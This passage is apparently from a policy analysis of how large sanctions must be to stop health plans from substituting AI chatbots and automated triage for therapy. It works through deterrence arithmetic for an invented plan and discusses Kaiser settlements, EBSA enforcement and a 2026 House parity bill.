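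This ban is the closest existing precedent for regulating AI triage, because automated triage also turns a patient's answers into a decision about care. The ban applies to that step whatever the technology, so a regulator enforcing it would not have to prove that the software counts as AI. Kaiser has contested the union's complaint about its e-visit on that point.

The settlement also covers the e-visit. Kaiser must notify five groups of members that they may be owed money. One group is members whom an e-visit sent to self-help or educational material without contact details for making an appointment, and who saw no one in the network over the next three months. The department therefore treated an automated referral to self-help as a possible failure to provide care. But members of this group get money only if they went on to pay for a clinician outside the network, so someone who followed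 the advice, used the app and got worse without paying for outside care gets nothing.

As a precedent, the ban has other limits. It names one index, and Kaiser could argue that the e-visit's depression and anxiety scores are something else. The words "sole determinant" would allow a clinician to approve the software's answer after a glance. The ban does not bind other payers. Still, the union ran its four tests of the e-visit between April and June 2026, the first quarter Kaiser had to report on. The settlement releases Kaiser only for the period up to February 2026, so the department can investigate what the tests found.

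### How large a sanction has to be

The invented plan gains $1.44 million a year when a chatbot that costs $1 per member per month replaces 30% of its therapy sessions. If the plan expects a 10% chance of being caught, a sanction of $14.4 million would cost it $1.44 million on average, which cancels one year's gain. Only a larger sanction would make the substitution a bad bet:

sanction needed > yearly gain × years ÷ chance of being caught

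| Chance of being caught | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $144 million | $432 million | $720 million |
| 5% | $28.8 million | $86.4 million | $144 million |
| 10% | $14.4 million | $43.2 million | $72 million |
| 25% | $5.8 million | $17.3 million | $28.8 million |
| 50% | $2.9 million | $8.6 million | $14.4 million |

The chance in the table covers the whole period. If the plan instead had a separate 10% chance of being caught each year, its chance of being caught within five years would be 41%, and a sanction of $17.6 million would be enough to deter it, provided the regulator could count all five years.

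Nobody knows the chance that enforcement will reach a given plan. EBSA sent requests to 30 of about two million plans in the last two-year period. Counting every plan whose insurer or administrator made a correction, enforcement reached about 2% of plans in those two years, or 1% a year. A plan with 100,000 members is more likely to attract complaints than a small one, so its chance is probably higher than 1%. But a 50% chance would be hard to believe without routine audits.

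Delay weakens a sanction further. For a payer that can earn 5% a year on its money, losing $25.9 million in twelve years, the time Wit has taken, is equivalent to losing $14.4 million today.

Actual penalties fall well short of what would deter payers. United's $14.3 million almost equals the penalty needed to deter the invented plan for one year, but that plan has 100,000 members and United is the country's largest health insurance group. Kaiser's two settlements total about $231 million, most of it money for care. Spread over only the 4.6 million people its clinicians serve in Northern California and the Central Valley, they come to $50 a member, or $5 million for a plan of the invented one's size. The fines alone, $52.8 million, come to less than $12 a member, or about $1.15 million for the invented plan, which is less than it gains in one year. The true figures per member are lower still,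 because the settlements also cover Southern California.

The sum leaves out legal fees, staff time spent on investigations and bad publicity. Many payers also comply simply because the law requires it. EBSA got plans covering 18 million people to change without any power to fine them, so a letter often works. A letter is a weaker deterrent when a payer has deliberately adopted a rule to save money, because the savings continue until the letter arrives.

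### Comparing the sanctions

This table applies each sanction to the invented plan. The excise tax row assumes that a chatbot has wholly replaced therapy for 2,400 members.

| Sanction | Cost to the invented plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, at Kaiser's rate per member | $1.15 million | Smaller than one year's gain |
| Repaying members who bought care elsewhere | About $288,000 | Misses everyone who went without |
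| Reprocessing denied claims | Close to nothing | Steering members to software leaves no denials |
| Restoring the lost therapy sessions | $2.64 million a year | Needs therapists who are available |
| Monitoring | The cost of the reports | The payer writes the reports |
| Suit by one member for ten sessions | $1,100 plus legal fees | Hardly anyone will sue |
| Losing employers with 16,000 members | Up to $14.4 million a year | Employers have to notice the problem |
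| Excise tax of $100 a day per person | Up to $87.6 million a year | Regulators have never used it |

**Repaying members.** The $288,000 is what the plan would repay if members bought one in ten of the 24,000 lost sessions themselves, at $150 each, and the plan covered all but the $30 copayment. Repayment helps those members, but it is a weak deterrent because the amount rises with the number of people who could afford to pay a therapist themselves, and a payer saves most on those who couldn't.

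Reprocessing claims works well when a plan has wrongly refused to pay bills. In one drug-testing case, a contractor reprocessed 3,000 claims worth nearly $2 million. But when a booking page leads a member to a chatbot instead of a therapy session, there is no claim to reprocess.

**Mandated hiring.** An order to restore the sessions ends the payer's savings. The payer would again have to pay for $2.64 million of therapy a year, and would still owe the chatbot's fee until it canceled the contract. California's settlement with Kaiser is the nearest example, since three-quarters of the money goes to improving care. The federal settlement requires only "reasonable efforts", including recruitment where necessary. Such an order doesn't recover past savings, so it needs to be combined with a fine.

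**Monitoring.** A payer that has to report its waiting times every quarter is more likely to be caught, so a smaller fine can deter it. If monitoring raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the fine needed for one year would fall from $14.4 million to $2.9 million. Kaiser's reports measure appointments with the medical groups' clinicians, which should keep instant software "appointments" out of the figures. The department can also ask for the underlying data.

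**Private suits.** In an ordinary suit under ERISA, a member can win the benefits the plan owed, with legal fees at the judge's discretion. That isn't much help to someone who lost ten sessions of therapy. Members with large claims do sue, but even they may win little at first. Mealey's *In Mixed Ruling, 9th Circuit Approves Denial Of Coverage For Wilderness Program* (2025) reports that an appeals court found a plan had wrongly refused residential treatment, but sent the claim back for reprocessing and canceled an award of nearly $50,000 in legal fees and costs. A class action spreads the expense of suing over thousands of members, but the benefit claims in Wit failed as a class.

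**Loss of contract.** At the 85% minimum loss ratio, an insurer charging $6,000 a year per member can keep up to $900 of it for overhead and profit. If employers with 16,000 members left, it would lose up to $14.4 million a year, although it would also save some overhead. An employer with good data can check at every renewal, so its chance of catching the insurer can be higher than 10%. If the employer were certain to notice, losing 1,600 members would cancel the insurer's $1.44 million gain. San Francisco's public employers pay Kaiser $508 million a year, more than twice what Kaiser has agreed to pay in the two settlements combined.

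But when an employer switches insurers, many employees lose their doctors, and the new insurer's network may be just as thin. The threat of dismissal also doesn't deter a self-funded employer that wants the savings for itself, because only its administrator can be dismissed.

For the 2,400 members, the excise tax would be $240,000 a day, so six days of it would wipe out the plan's yearly gain. Even a 2% chance of paying it for a year would deter the plan. But if an employer had reasonable cause and didn't willfully neglect the law, the tax code limits the bill to $500,000 a year or 10% of the employer's health plan spending, whichever is lower. That is about a third of the plan's gain, so whether the tax deters the plan depends almost entirely on whether the government can show that the employer knew what it was doing.

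### The June 2026 House bill

The *Mental Health Parity Enforcement and Funding Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean, would let the Labor Department impose fines for parity violations by extending an ERISA penalty that now applies to the misuse of genetic information. The penalty is $100 a day for each person affected, before inflation adjustments, with a limit for unintentional failures much like the one on the excise tax.

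The larger change is that the department could fine employers, plan administrators, insurers and "service providers", so in the drug-testing case it could have directly fined the company that denied the claims. A chatbot vendor working for a plan might also count as a service provider, though the bill doesn't define the term. EBSA would get $30 million a year from 2027 to 2031. The penalties would apply only to plan years beginning more than a year after the bill became law.

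The International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *HR 9551* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction on June 30 and its referral to a committee. The idea has supporters in both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Parity Enforcement Act of 2025* (2025), from the Democrat Donald Norcross, has very similar wording. The American Hospital Association's *House passes bill to strengthen mental health parity protections for workers* (2022) reports that the House voted 220 to 205 in September 2022 for a broader bill on the department's powers. That bill never became law.

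EBSA has asked Congress for such powers since 2016, and in January 2025 it told its inspector general that it would keep asking. The next report to Congress, the first under the Trump administration, did not include the request, according to Crowell & Moring.

Large employers opposed the 2022 bill. The HR Policy Association, which represents their human resources executives, argued that the department shouldn't fine anyone before it had finished the rules on how plans prove parity. That argument is stronger now, because the government has suspended most of the 2024 rule and promised a new one. It is much weaker against a fine for a written AI-first requirement with no medical equivalent, because the 2013 rule already forbids that.

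### When the shortage isn't the payer's fault

Payers' most serious objection to heavier sanctions is their complaint that they can't control how many therapists there are. A regulator that fined a plan for long waits in a county with no psychiatrist would be punishing it for where its members live. Employers can also object that they often don't know what their administrators are doing, and the drug-testing case supports this. The interested groups that the inspector general surveyed generally favored fines, but some wanted them only for parties that were responsible and had acted in bad faith.

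The objection is also a point about deterrence, because fining innocent plans makes fines less effective. What influences a plan is how much more likely it is to pay if it breaks the rules:

sanction needed > yearly gain ÷ (chance of a fine if guilty − chance of a fine if innocent)

Suppose a regulator fines 10% of plans that replace therapists with software, but also 5% of honest plans whose waits are long because of a shortage. Fining the honest plans doubles the fine needed to offset one year's gain from replacing therapists, from $14.4 million to $28.8 million. If both kinds of plan were equally likely to be fined, no fine would give a plan a reason to keep its therapists. Plans would either pay the fine as a cost of doing business in that county or leave.

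A regulator can separate the two by penalizing decisions instead of waiting times. Payers don't control the supply of psychiatrists, but they do decide what fee to offer, how quickly to admit clinicians who apply to join the network, whether to pay for video therapy from elsewhere in the state, and how ill a member must be before the chatbot refers them to a person. A plan that can document reasonable choices on all of these should not be penalized for a long wait.
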